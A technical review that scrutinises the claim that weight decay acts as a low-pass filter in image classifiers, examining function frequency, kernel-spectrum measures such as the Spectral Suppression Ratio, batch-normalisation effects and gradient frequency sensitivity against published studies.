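The low scores without weight decay suggest that training stopped early. If explained variance has its usual meaning, one minus the unexplained share of the variance, the unregularised network captured only about 40% of the target overall. Lu's learning curves also show the network's fit to sin 50x still improving as training proceeds. Lu gives neither the optimiser nor the number of training steps. Rahaman and colleagues' network eventually fit faster waves, but it was deeper, and in their other experiments depth considerably improved the fit at high frequencies.

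As in the linear model, a network that has not finished training is a poor baseline for testing whether weight decay acts as a low-pass filter, because anything that slows learning delays the high-frequency waves most. Weight decay could slow learning just by opposing the growth of the weights.

A rough calculation shows how much of Lu's result a slowdown could explain. Suppose the unexplained share of each wave shrinks exponentially, as in the simple picture above. Halving the training time then replaces that share with its square root. For sin 5x, the unexplained share without decay is 0.201, so it would become 0.449, and the explained variance would be 0.551 instead of 0.799. The losses relative to the full run are:

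| Wave | Half the training, no decay (calculated) | λ = 0.001 (Lu) | λ = 0.01 (Lu) |
|---|---|---|---|
| sin 5x | 31% | 3% | 30% |
| sin 20x | 45% | 43% | 75% |
| sin 50x | 49% | 34% | 61% |

Stopping early involves no filter but also looks selective, though less so than weight decay. Strong decay shrank the slowest wave about as much as halving the training would, but shrank the middle wave far more than halving would. Moderate decay barely shrank the slowest wave but removed over two fifths of the middle one, which no single slowdown can reproduce in this model. Lu's results are therefore some evidence of more than uniformly slower learning, if each wave's rate stays fixed during training. In a real network the rates change, and the slow wave may have levelled off at about 0.8 for an unrelated reason, in which case a delay would hardly have affected it.

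Longer training would help show whether weight decay acts as a filter or only delays learning. In the simple picture, a network without a penalty eventually fits every wave completely, while a ridge penalty stops each wave at κ/(κ + λ) of its height. The scores with and without weight decay should therefore stay apart if it filters, but converge if it only delays learning. Lu describes the curve for sin 50x at λ = 0.001 as flat, which suggests a limit more than a delay, but a very slow rise would also look flat over a short run.

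### Function frequency in image classifiers

Results for inputs on a line may not carry over to photographs, because high frequencies are unusually hard to fit on a line. When Rahaman and colleagues placed the inputs on a flower-shaped curve in the plane, networks learned high frequencies more easily the more petals the flower had. This happens because a function can vary slowly across the plane and still vary quickly along a curve that keeps doubling back. Images probably also occupy a complicated, curved region of pixel space, so the frequency of the learned function has to be measured on real classifiers.

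Fridovich-Keil and colleagues did this for six convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, using two methods. In the first, they added a wave to the training labels. The wave was a function of the image's norm (the square root of its summed squared pixel values), which roughly reflects its contrast. They compared the network's error on the original labels with its error on the altered ones. Once the network starts to fit the wave, its error on the altered labels keeps falling while its error on the originals stalls or rises. One network started to fit a wave with one cycle per 25 units of norm after about 150 passes through the data. All six learned lower-frequency waves earlier, and wider networks learned a given wave sooner than narrow ones of the same design.

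This method requires training a new network for every wave, and it changes the labels. The second method works on a network that is already trained. The researchers gradually blended one test image into another and measured how quickly the network's predictions changed, separately for pairs from the same class and pairs from different classes. This measure is also indirect, because the blends are not natural photographs and a straight path covers very little of image space.

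As training proceeded, predictions varied more slowly along paths between images of the same class and more quickly along paths between images of different classes. Adding training examples had the same two effects, as did self-distillation, in which a network learns from the predictions of an earlier copy of itself. The self-distilled network was also more accurate than the earlier one. Ten networks trained on ImageNet also developed a wider gap in function frequency between the two kinds of path, although function frequency rose sharply overall in two of them, both CoAtNets.

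Lowering a function's frequency therefore does not always improve generalisation. The function with the lowest frequency gives the same answer for every image, and on CIFAR-10 it would be right 10% of the time. A good classifier has to change its answer between a cat and a truck while giving the same answer for different cats. Some tasks also require high frequencies throughout. Xu and colleagues give the example of parity, where the answer is whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Changing any one bit changes the answer, and neural networks generalise badly on this task.

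Fridovich-Keil and colleagues also varied weight decay directly. In the October 2021 version of their paper, stronger decay made one network slower to fit a high-frequency wave in the labels, and its predictions changed more gradually both within and between classes. Adding training examples had the opposite effect between classes, where predictions changed less gradually. Test accuracy was highest at decay strengths of 0.0005 and 0.001, and lower with weaker or stronger decay.

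That version measured how far the prediction moved from its starting point along each path. A later version instead used the share of high frequencies in a Fourier transform of the predictions, and at least one conclusion changed. The data augmentation method RandAugment made networks slightly less smooth within classes by the first measure, but with the second measure, the more effective augmentation methods lowered within-class frequency in all six networks. The finding that weight decay smooths predictions between classes may therefore also depend on the measure.

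The delay in learning fast label waves is better supported, since the later version reports it for all six networks. In PyramidNet, the most accurate of the six, stronger decay delayed fitting the wave, but the network could then fit it about as well as with weaker decay. This looks like slower learning rather than permanent filtering. Overall, weight decay holds back high frequencies in the functions that image classifiers learn, but it is unclear how much of the effect would remain after longer training.

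### What function frequency implies for blur and noise

Two networks can have the same function frequency but respond differently to blur. Suppose u is the strength of a coarse pattern in an image and v is the strength of a fine one, on the same scale. One network outputs sin u and the other outputs sin v. Their function frequencies are identical because swapping the two patterns turns one function into the other. Blur that removes the fine pattern sets v to zero, which leaves the first network's output unchanged but makes the second network's output zero for every image. An overall measure of function frequency therefore cannot predict which of these networks will cope with blur.

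White noise is different because it disturbs u and v equally. If the noise on an input x has standard deviation σ, the average of sin kx over the noise is e^(−k²σ²/2) times its original value. With σ = 0.02, sin 5x keeps 99.5% of its height and sin 50x keeps 61%. A network that relies on slowly varying functions should therefore be less affected by white noise. If weight decay lowers the frequency of the learned function, this is a second reason to expect weight decay to help against noise, contrary to Lu's claim about noise.

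This expectation is weaker for a classifier than for a single wave, because noise causes an error only when it pushes an image across a boundary between classes. A network's output can vary very little within each class even if the boundaries are close to many images. To predict the effect of blur, we would need to know how strongly the output depends on fine detail. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues came closest to measuring this with their label waves along chosen spatial frequencies. But they measured how quickly networks learn an artificial error in the labels, while accuracy on blurred photographs depends on which features a network uses to recognise the objects.

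## Measuring the spectrum of convolution kernels

A kernel's spectrum gives the kernel's response at each spatial frequency, so it is more informative about which image details a network uses than function frequency, which does not show this. Lu's main evidence that weight decay acts as a low-pass filter is that kernels trained with it had less high-frequency energy than kernels trained without it. But this measure doesn't distinguish a kernel that has become smoother from one that has only become smaller, and in a network with batch normalisation, shrinking a kernel doesn't change how the network classifies any image.

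### Discrete radial profiling

A convolutional layer has one small kernel for each pair of input and output channels. Lu takes each 3×3 kernel W and computes its two-dimensional Fourier transform,

F(u, v) = Σ W(x, y)·e^(−2πi(ux + vy)/3),

summed over the nine weights. Here u and v are the numbers of cycles across the kernel in each direction, and each can be −1, 0 or 1. The power at each frequency is the squared size of F(u, v).

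The next step, which Lu calls discrete radial profiling, averages the powers of all components at the same distance, √(u² + v²), from zero frequency. A 3×3 grid has only three distances. Distance 0 contains one component, the sum of the weights. Distance 1 contains the four components for horizontal and vertical waves, and distance √2 contains the four diagonal ones. The usual method sorts frequencies into rings of equal width, which works on large grids but leaves some rings empty on a grid this small.

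For example, a smoothing kernel with rows (1, 2, 1), (2, 4, 2) and (1, 2, 1) has components of size 16 at distance 0, 4 at distance 1 and 1 at distance √2, so its radial profile is (256, 16, 1). A vertical-edge detector with (−1, 0, 1) in every row has the profile (0, 13.5, 0).

### The Spectral Suppression Ratio

Lu then reduces the profile to a single number, the Spectral Suppression Ratio (SSR). A threshold radius divides the frequencies into a low and a high band, and

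SSR = (initial high-frequency energy − final high-frequency energy) / initial high-frequency energy.

The initial energy is the energy of the random weights before training. An SSR of 0 means training left the high-frequency energy unchanged, and a negative SSR means it grew.

The threshold is "typically the median" of the radii, which is 1 for a 3×3 kernel, but Lu doesn't say whether radius 1 itself counts as high. Kernels like the edge detector above, whose energy is all at radius 1, could therefore be classified as either entirely high-frequency or entirely low-frequency.

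Lu trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs (passes through the training data), using stochastic gradient descent with momentum 0.9 and batches of 128 images. The learning rate started at 0.1 and fell along a cosine curve, and Lu randomly cropped and flipped the training images. One network had no regularisation, and another had weight decay of 0.001. A third used dropout, which switched off each unit with probability 0.5 during training. SSR covers only the first convolutional layer.

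| Training | SSR | Growth in high-frequency energy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | −4.463 | 5.46-fold | 92.03% |
| Weight decay | −1.397 | 2.40-fold | 94.46% |
| Dropout | −1.598 | 2.60-fold | 91.65% |

The growth factor is one minus the SSR. Weight decay limited the growth of high-frequency energy, but the energy still rose above its starting level in all three networks.

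Lu reports that weight decay suppressed high frequencies by a factor of 3.2. This is the ratio of the energies the two networks gained during training (4.463/1.397). If both networks started with the same energy, their final energies differ by a factor of about 2.3 (5.46/2.40). The smaller factor is the relevant one for how the trained kernels filter an image, because an image passes through all of a kernel's weights, not only the part that training added.

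Lu suggests that the network with weight decay may be the most accurate because it suppresses high frequencies. The dropout result doesn't fit this explanation well. Dropout raised the SSR almost as much as weight decay did, but that network was 2.8 percentage points less accurate than the one with weight decay, and slightly less accurate than the one with no regularisation. Lu suggests that dropout's randomness may interfere with learning useful low-frequency features. If so, SSR alone doesn't predict accuracy.

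### Filtering or shrinkage?

Multiplying a kernel by a constant a multiplies its power at every frequency by a². Reducing a 5.46-fold growth in power to 2.40-fold therefore requires a² = 0.439, so a = 0.662. If we multiplied every weight in the kernels trained without weight decay by 0.662, their SSR would change from −4.463 to −1.397. This would not be low-pass filtering, because power would fall by the same proportion at every frequency.

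Lu describes SSR as scale-invariant and claims that it separates filtering from changes in the overall size of the weights. SSR is scale-invariant in the sense that multiplying the initial and final weights by the same number leaves it unchanged, but weight decay changes only the final weights.

To decide between filtering and shrinkage we need the low-frequency energy as well, and Lu does not report it. Suppose that every network starts with 100 units of high-frequency energy, and that the network without weight decay finishes with 1,000 units of low-frequency energy. At least three outcomes for the network with weight decay would then fit the published SSR:

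| Outcome | Final low-frequency energy | Final high-frequency energy | SSR | High-frequency share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weight decay | 1,000 | 546 | −4.46 | 35% |
| Weight decay only shrinks | 439 | 240 | −1.40 | 35% |
| Weight decay acts as a low-pass filter | 1,000 | 240 | −1.40 | 19% |
| Weight decay acts as a high-pass filter | 200 | 240 | −1.40 | 55% |

Lu also plots the radial profile throughout training as a heat map, and notes that the high-frequency rows brighten without weight decay and stay dark with it. Shrinking all frequencies equally would darken those rows too.

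Weight decay could easily cause shrinkage by a third in this set-up. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 50 epochs take about 19,500 steps, with an average learning rate of about 0.05. PyTorch, the library that Lu used, adds the decay term to the gradient before applying momentum, which makes the decay about ten times as strong. With no gradient from the loss, the decay would shrink each weight to less than a ten-thousandth of its starting value.

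This calculation also suggests that weight decay could change a kernel's shape even if it acts equally on every frequency. Random initial weights have equal expected power at every frequency, and they remain in the final kernel, added to what the network has learned, unless weight decay shrinks them away. If the learned part is uncorrelated with the initial weights, they account for 1 of the 5.46 units of high-frequency energy in Lu's unregularised network. Removing them would therefore explain about a third of the drop to 2.40. The rest must come from shrinkage, filtering or both.

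### Batch normalisation and the effective learning rate

In a standard ResNet-18, batch normalisation comes directly after the first convolution and cancels the scale of its weights. Multiplying those weights by 0.662 therefore doesn't change the network's output for any image, whether clean, blurred or noisy. If shrinkage explains the difference in SSR, that difference can't have caused Lu's results on low resolution and noise.

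Weight decay still affects such a network by changing how fast it trains. Van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, showed that an L2 penalty doesn't make a normalised network's function simpler, but that smaller weights make the network learn faster. Halving a layer's weights leaves its output unchanged but doubles the gradient. The update is then twice as large and the weight vector half as long, so the vector's direction changes four times as fast. Since only the direction affects the output, the effective learning rate is η/‖w‖², where η is the nominal learning rate and ‖w‖ is the vector's length. Multiplying the weights by 0.662 would raise it about 2.3-fold.

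In van Laarhoven's simple model of late training, noisy gradient steps lengthen the weight vector and decay shortens it, until the two balance. At that point ‖w‖² is proportional to √(η/λ). Quadrupling λ then halves the kernel's total energy, and if its shape stays the same, halves the energy at every frequency. Stronger decay would therefore push SSR towards zero, and eventually above it, with no filtering at all. The effective learning rate at the balance point is proportional to √(ηλ). (The paper prints this as √(η/λ), which does not follow from its own formula for the weights.)

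Van Laarhoven tested the model on CIFAR-10, using a network with four convolutional layers. The length of the first layer's weights roughly followed the predicted law in runs that had time to converge, and test error was about the same for settings with the same effective learning rate. When van Laarhoven rescaled the weights to length 1 after every update, only large values of λ noticeably affected test error.

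*Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) tested this more directly by training a 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. Without weight decay, the first layer's effective learning rate fell tenfold over the first 50 epochs because the layer's weights kept growing. With weight decay, the effective rate stayed roughly constant until the researchers lowered the nominal rate.

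Zhang and colleagues then trained a network without weight decay, but after each epoch rescaled every layer's weights to the length they had in the network with weight decay. This reproduced almost all the improvement in test accuracy. Adding ordinary weight decay to the final layer, the only one without batch normalisation, recovered the rest.

The rescaling result offers a different explanation for the 2.4 percentage points of accuracy that Lu's network gained from weight decay. Zhang and colleagues' ResNet gained 2.2 points on CIFAR-10 under similar conditions, from 92.95% to 95.14%. If the rescaling result carries over to CIFAR-10, most of such a gain could occur without a penalty that favours low frequencies, because rescaling a kernel multiplies every frequency by the same factor.

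Later work agrees with this account of normalised networks. *From Learning Rates to Rotational Schedules* (2026) shows that a step with weight decay leaves the weights pointing in exactly the same direction as a step without decay whose learning rate is η/(1 − ηλ) instead of η. At Lu's highest learning rate, ignoring momentum, this is an increase of 0.01%. Weight decay must therefore influence the shape of a normalised kernel almost entirely through its accumulated effect on the length of the weights.

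*Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) found that weight decay shrank two normalised layers much more than the network's unnormalised output layer. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025) summarises several theoretical studies in which the long-run behaviour of such networks depends on the product ηλ.

Weight decay could still act as a low-pass filter, because a higher effective learning rate could itself change which frequencies a kernel learns. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) reviews research on "rotational equilibrium", a state in which weight decay makes the weights of all normalised layers turn by about the same angle per update. Without weight decay, a layer whose weights grow turns more and more slowly, so it may finish training closer to its random starting direction, where its spectrum is flat. If training favours low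 frequencies, the network with weight decay would end up with smoother kernels simply because they had turned further.

We could test this by repeating Zhang and colleagues' rescaling experiment and measuring the shape of the kernel spectra. If the rescaled network's kernels became as smooth as those trained with weight decay, the smoothing would come from the effective learning rate.

The effect of weight decay also depends on the optimiser. Zhang and colleagues also studied K-FAC, which adjusts its steps using an estimate of the loss function's curvature. For a linear network trained with one version of K-FAC, weight decay is equivalent to a penalty on the squared derivatives of the output with respect to the input. Bishop derived the same penalty from training with noise, so it should help against small amounts of noise. Weight decay with K-FAC also reduced these derivatives considerably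 in nonlinear classifiers. But Lu used ordinary gradient descent with momentum, and for that optimiser Zhang and colleagues attribute weight decay's benefit to the effective learning rate.

### What a 3×3 transform misses

A measure that used only the three radii would be crude, even if it were perfectly scale-free. Along each axis, a 3×3 transform samples just two frequencies, zero and one cycle per three pixels, which is about 10.7 cycles across a 32-pixel image. It does not sample the frequencies between these two, which contain most of the power in a photograph, or the finest stripes, at 16 cycles.

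The gaps can hide large differences between kernels. Compare the row kernel −1, 0, 1, which detects edges, with 1, −2, 1, which detects thin lines. When we scale both so that their squared weights add up to 1, their three-point power spectra are identical. To see how they treat an actual image, we can place each kernel on a 32-pixel row, fill the other positions with zeros and transform the whole row. This is called zero-padding, and it gives the kernel's response to every wave that fits on the row. The formula also works for the frequency of 10.7 cycles, which lies between two of these waves:

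| Cycles across 32 pixels | Power response, −1, 0, 1 | Power response, 1, −2, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| 10.7 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 16 | 0 | 2.67 |

The edge detector responds most strongly at 8 cycles and not at all to the finest stripe, while the line detector responds most strongly to the finest stripe. Their responses are equal only at 10.7 cycles, the one non-zero frequency that the short transform samples. Replacing all of a network's line detectors with edge detectors would therefore make it much less sensitive to fine detail without changing its radial profile.

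Lu acknowledges that SSR covers only the first layer. In Lu's version of ResNet-18, which uses 3×3 kernels in the first layer instead of the standard 7×7, that layer has 1,728 of the network's roughly 11 million weights. The first layer is a reasonable place to start because it is the only one that acts directly on pixels, but later layers can amplify or discard what it passes on.

Extending the measurement to later layers takes care because ResNet-18 repeatedly halves the resolution of its feature maps. After three halvings, a wave that repeats every three positions in the feature map corresponds to one that repeats every 24 pixels in the original image. A high frequency in a late layer's kernel may therefore be a low frequency in the original image.

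### Scale-free measures of kernel shape

A simple replacement for SSR is the ratio of high-frequency to total energy, which doesn't change when the kernel is multiplied by a constant. Batch normalisation cancels the scale of each output channel separately, so it is best to compute the ratio for each channel and then average. Otherwise the channels with the largest weights dominate the average. For future work, Lu proposes a training penalty on a similar ratio, that of high- to low-frequency energy, but doesn't report it for the networks already trained.

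The ratio should come from zero-padded kernels in every layer, and from several training runs with different random seeds. Lu reports one SSR value per method but does not report how much it varies between runs. Godfrey and colleagues' theory already treats each kernel as a grid the size of the image, which means zero-padding a 3×3 kernel.

In *The Mechanics of CNN Filtering with Rectification*, Frija-Altarac and Toews (2025) made a similar measurement for trained networks in general. They used the discrete cosine transform, which splits a 3×3 kernel into nine patterns and, unlike the radial profile, separates edge detectors from line detectors. They calculated the share of each kernel's energy in each pattern, then averaged the shares over all layers.

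Before training, the kernels' energy was spread evenly, so the three smoothest patterns (a constant and two gradients) held about a third of it. After training on ImageNet, they held 79% in VGG16 and 62% in ResNet50. The kernels therefore became smoother during training, but Frija-Altarac and Toews didn't vary weight decay, so we can't tell from their results how much it contributed.

Frija-Altarac and Toews also tested whether the remaining patterns are useful. When they trained VGG16 on CIFAR-100 with kernels built from only the three smoothest patterns, it reached 66.6% accuracy, compared with 73.0% with all nine. ResNet20 reached 62.8% with three patterns and 68.1% with nine. In both networks, accuracy rose each time they allowed more patterns.

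Kernels without the finer patterns gave worse results on clean images, which counts against Lu's description of high-frequency kernel energy as "noise". But removing these patterns completely is much more drastic than weakening them, and a moderate reduction could still help.

*DFReg* (2025) plots kernel spectra from an early and an intermediate layer of networks trained with dropout, batch normalisation or a new penalty on the distribution of the weights. In the early layer, the kernels were mainly low-pass under all three methods. In the intermediate layer, the spectra differed only subtly between methods. The comparison did not include weight decay.

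The closest test of weight decay itself comes from networks that solve physics equations. George, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Incremental Spatial and Spectral Learning of Neural Operators for Solving Large-Scale PDEs*, studied Fourier neural operators, which predict things like the motion of a fluid. Each layer of such a network splits its input into waves of different frequencies and multiplies each frequency by its own matrix of learned weights. Because the weights are already separated by frequency, there is no small kernel to transform, and the sum of a matrix's squared entries shows how strongly the layer passes on that frequency.

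George and colleagues tracked these strengths during training. With weight decay, they settled within about 100 iterations, and lower frequencies were stronger than higher ones. Without it, all the strengths kept growing and this order broke down, so that some high frequencies also became strong. Uniform shrinkage can't change the order of the strengths, so weight decay did more than shrink all the weights uniformly.

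This is better evidence of low-pass filtering than SSR. It also fits the linear theory, because the solutions to these equations usually have most of their energy at low frequencies. George and colleagues also define a scale-free measure, the share of total strength in the lowest K frequencies, but they use it to decide when a network needs more frequencies and support their comparison of weight decay with plots alone. They also found that the decay strength that worked best overall was too high for some layers and made those layers' spectra unstable.

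The result may not carry over to image classifiers. A Fourier neural operator can adjust each frequency independently, which a 3×3 kernel can't do. George and colleagues also used Adam by default. If weight decay was applied as an L2 penalty, Adam's rescaling would have shrunk the weights with small gradients fastest, and in this kind of data those weights probably belong to high frequencies. Gradient descent with momentum, which Lu used, doesn't have this effect.

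## Measuring sensitivity to frequencies in the input image

A kernel's spectrum describes only one layer, but the claim is that the whole network acts as a low-pass filter. If so, its output should change less when a fine pattern is added to an image than when a coarse one is. Researchers can measure this by altering an image at one spatial frequency and recording how the output changes. This method works for any architecture, and batch normalisation doesn't distort the results because the method compares images with outputs and doesn't use the weights.

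### The gradient at each frequency

Let e be a wave of one spatial frequency, scaled so that its squared pixel values add up to 1. Adding a small amount ε of this wave to an image x changes the network's output f by about ε·(∇f(x)·e). The size of the derivative ∇f(x)·e is the network's sensitivity to that frequency at that image. In a linear model, this sensitivity is the size of the coefficient v, which the ridge formula predicts.

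Frequencies here are spatial frequencies in the input image, which are different from the frequencies of the learned function. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) treats the spatial spectrum of the gradient and the spectrum of the network as a function of pixel values as separate quantities.

Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, prove that the Fourier transform of the gradient with respect to the pixels is the gradient with respect to the Fourier components. One backward pass per image therefore gives the sensitivity at every frequency, without testing the waves one at a time.

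The published curves are not all comparable. Godfrey and colleagues average the size of the derivatives over all waves with the same number of cycles, whatever their direction. Krishnamachari and colleagues square the derivatives and add them up. A 32-pixel-square image has roughly four times as many waves with 12 cycles as with 3, so for a network that is equally sensitive to every wave, averaging gives a flat curve and adding gives a rising one.

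Both groups divide each curve by its total, so only its shape matters. Uniform shrinkage, which can be mistaken for filtering in Lu's SSR, doesn't affect these curves. The drawback is that a network half as sensitive at every frequency gets the same curve, even though it may cope better with noise.

The gradient also describes only the effect of very small changes in the input. At zero, sin 50v is ten times as steep as 5u, but it can never change by more than 2, while 5u changes by 5 when u goes from 0 to 1.

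### Fourier heat maps

A Fourier heat map shows the effect of larger changes. Yin and colleagues add a single wave of fixed norm and random sign to each test image and record the network's error rate. They repeat this for every frequency, and each cell of the map shows the error rate for one frequency. On CIFAR-10 they used a norm of 4, which shifts a typical pixel by about an eighth of the brightness range. White noise of the same norm would spread its energy over all 1,024 frequencies.

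In a linear model, the average squared change in output under white noise equals the mean of the squared changes under single waves of the same norm. Error rates don't average this way, and nonlinear steps mix frequencies, so we can't predict a network's error under white noise by averaging the cells of its heat map.

With ordinary training, Yin and colleagues' networks were highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. However, their main ImageNet map stops at 31 cycles, while a 224-pixel image can hold up to 112, so even the highest frequencies on the map are fairly coarse. The map also depends on the chosen norm. At a norm of 40 instead of 15.7, the error was at least 95% over a large area around the lowest frequencies, so the map can't show which of those frequencies the network is most sensitive to.

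Both tools add something to the image, whereas blur removes components that are already there. In a linear model, removing a component changes the output by v times the component's strength. Under the 1/f² law, a component at 1 cycle is 16 times as strong as one at 16 cycles. If the network is equally sensitive to both, removing the 16-cycle component therefore changes the output only a sixteenth as much. To predict the effect of blur, we have to multiply the sensitivity curve by the spectrum of the images.

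### Weight decay and the spectrum of the training images

The linear theory predicts the shape of the sensitivity curve. If every frequency is equally well correlated with the label, the ridge coefficient at each frequency is proportional to √τ/(τ + λ), where τ is the variance of the training images at that frequency and λ is the strength of the penalty. Without a penalty, the coefficient is proportional to 1/√τ, which is largest at high frequencies, where photographs vary least. With a very strong penalty, it is proportional to √τ, so the sensitivity curve has the same shape as the spectrum of the training images.

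With the variances used earlier (1,600 at 1 cycle and 6.25 at 16 cycles), the unpenalised model is 16 times as sensitive at 16 cycles as at 1. At λ = 100 it is equally sensitive at both, and about twice as sensitive at 4 cycles. With a much larger λ it is 16 times as sensitive at 1 cycle as at 16. So finding that a network is most sensitive to middle or high frequencies doesn't refute the filter claim.

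Godfrey and colleagues tested the theory on several families of convolutional network:

- ConvActually networks, which apply a ReLU after each convolution and have kernels as large as the image, as in the theory.
- The Myrtle CNN, a small network with small kernels and pooling.
- VGG networks, which are deeper but have no residual connections.
- ResNets, which do.

They trained these on CIFAR-10, and the VGGs also on ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. For each setting they trained five networks from random starting weights. They reduced the learning rate whenever validation accuracy stalled, and stopped only when the rate was tiny or training reached a maximum length. Unfinished training is therefore a less likely explanation for their results than for Lu's sine-wave results.

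They also trained networks on high-pass filtered copies of the images. For CIFAR-10, they deleted every wave with at most 8 cycles in each direction, about a quarter of all frequencies. This left images whose variance was greatest at middle frequencies. Stronger weight decay should push convolutional networks trained on these images towards middle frequencies if their usual preference for low frequencies comes from the data, and towards low frequencies if it doesn't.

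| Networks and images | Effect of stronger weight decay | Effect of greater depth |
|---|---|---|
| ConvActually, CIFAR-10 | Sensitivity follows the images more closely | Sensitivity follows the images more closely |
| Myrtle CNN, CIFAR-10 | Sensitivity follows the images more closely | – |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | – | Unclear on ordinary images, closer match on high-pass copies |
| VGG, ImageNette | Weak effect in the predicted direction on ordinary images | Weak effect in the predicted direction on ordinary images |
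| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | High-frequency sensitivity seems to rise | No clear trend |

The ConvActually results are the best evidence so far for the filter claim. Godfrey and colleagues trained four-layer networks on either ordinary or high-pass images. As weight decay increased, the networks' sensitivity curves came to resemble the spectrum of their training images. Weight decay therefore acts as a low-pass filter in these networks because most of the variance in photographs is at low frequencies. The measure covers the whole network and is unaffected by uniform shrinkage, so the result avoids both main problems with SSR.

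The effects were smaller on ImageNette. The first high-pass filter removed well under 1% of the frequencies, and the VGGs trained on the filtered images had only small peaks in sensitivity near the cutoff. When the researchers removed 25% instead, the difference from ordinary training was larger, and weight decay had an especially strong effect on an 11-layer VGG. The effect of depth remained unclear.

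### Where the predictions fail

Networks trained on high-pass images were still somewhat sensitive to the lowest frequencies, which those images did not contain. They were generally less sensitive to these frequencies than networks trained on ordinary images, but the difference was not always statistically significant. The VGGs trained on high-pass CIFAR-10 had U-shaped sensitivity curves with the minimum near the cutoff. Godfrey and colleagues take this as support for the idea that the training data influences sensitivity, since the curves for ordinary images mostly fell with frequency. But a curve that closely followed the high-pass spectrum would be low below the cutoff and highest at middle frequencies.

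Godfrey and colleagues measured the networks before training and found that training on high-pass images increased low-frequency sensitivity in most of the nonlinear networks. The sensitivity in those networks was therefore not just left over from the random starting weights. Only the linear networks behaved as that explanation predicts. In a linear model, at least, images without low frequencies produce no gradient that would change the starting weights' response to low frequencies.

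They consider nonlinear steps, small kernels and pooling more likely causes. The four-pixel stripe 1, −1, 1, −1 shows how a ReLU could have this effect. Its average after the ReLU is 0.5, but brightening every pixel by 0.5 first raises that average to 0.75. A network that learned to detect stripes through this average would also respond to brightness, even if brightness never varied in its training images.

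The failure with ResNets matters more for Lu's claim, because Lu trained a ResNet-18. The sensitivity of Godfrey and colleagues' ResNets did depend somewhat on the training data, dropping off at the highest frequencies after training on ordinary images and forming a U-shaped curve after training on high-pass ones. But as weight decay increased, the curves seemed to tilt towards greater sensitivity at high frequencies, which is the opposite of what the filter claim requires for photographs.

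Godfrey and colleagues do not know what causes the reversal. Residual connections could weaken the predicted effect but don't explain why it reverses. Batch normalisation, which ResNets also normally use, is another possible cause. Comparing ResNets with ConvActually networks cannot separate the two. A direct test would be to train the same ResNet with and without each component at several decay strengths.

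The learning objective can also outweigh the penalty. Godfrey and colleagues trained AlexNets, an older type of convolutional network, with a contrastive loss, which uses no class labels. This loss favors similar outputs for matching images and an even spread of all outputs over a sphere. The synthetic training images had a spectrum like that of photographs, with most of their variance at low frequencies, yet sensitivity rose with frequency in every network.

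Their suggested explanation, which they don't prove, is that a network equally sensitive to every frequency would produce outputs that vary mostly with the low frequencies, and such outputs can't cover a sphere evenly. The network therefore has to amplify the faint high frequencies. Under the 1/f² law, a component at 16 cycles needs a coefficient 16 times as large as that of a component at 1 cycle to contribute the same variance.

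### Datasets and architectures

Krishnamachari and colleagues found that sensitivity to different frequencies varied greatly between datasets. With standard training, networks were most sensitive to high frequencies on CIFAR-10, to middle frequencies on ImageNet, and to low frequencies on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They used the same weight decay, 0.0005, for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, so the strength of the decay alone does not determine the preference. Training on noisy or heavily blurred copies of CIFAR-10 moved sensitivity towards lower frequencies. Adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network, had the same effect on every dataset.

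The CIFAR-10 result appears to conflict with the falling curves that Godfrey and colleagues found for VGGs. Adding up derivatives instead of averaging them exaggerates high frequencies, but that can't fully explain the difference. Krishnamachari and colleagues also tested each wave separately to make heat maps, and the standard CIFAR-10 network still made most errors at medium to high frequencies. That network was a ResNet50, and Yin's CIFAR-10 network was also residual, so architecture may account for part of the difference.

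Evidence is mixed on vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine them using self-attention. Krishnamachari and colleagues found one that was sensitive to middle and high frequencies. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports a high-frequency ratio of 0.37 for the gradients of a transformer, ViT-B/16, and 0.55 for ResNet50. It averages the logarithm of the gradient spectrum over waves of the same frequency, so its numbers aren't comparable with the earlier ones. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) also points to lower frequencies in transformers. The low and middle frequencies of adversarial images mattered most for transformers, compared with the middle and high frequencies for convolutional networks.

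*Beyond Compression* (2026) cites earlier work reporting that self-attention progressively weakens high frequencies with depth. If so, a network's low-pass tendency could come from its architecture rather than from weight decay. The training data also matter. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), a standard ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet relied less on high frequencies than its CIFAR-10 counterpart.

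Several of these studies infer sensitivity from adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an image designed to make a network err. Algorithms usually compute these changes by following the gradient, and Krishnamachari and colleagues found that the spectra of the perturbations closely match gradient sensitivity. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, used this method on convolutional networks, some of which they had trained to match human brain activity. In all the networks, the perturbations had little power at the lowest frequencies and more towards the high ones.

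Their results also show that dividing frequencies only into "low" and "high" can hide much of the pattern. The networks that best resisted adversarial perturbations relied more on frequencies below 3.5 cycles and between 28 and 56, but less on those from 7 to 14 and from 56 to 112. *FastDINOv2* (2025) reports a similarly uneven pattern in the heat map of a network pre-trained with a frequency-based curriculum. The network's error was much lower than the baseline's in the low-to-middle range but higher in the middle-to-high range.

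### From sensitivity to blur and noise

Godfrey and colleagues warn that gradient sensitivity "represents a very small corner of a broader picture of model robustness". They add that it does not cover behaviour on corrupted images, and they did not test their networks on any. Their results therefore support the filter claim but not the claims about blur and noise.

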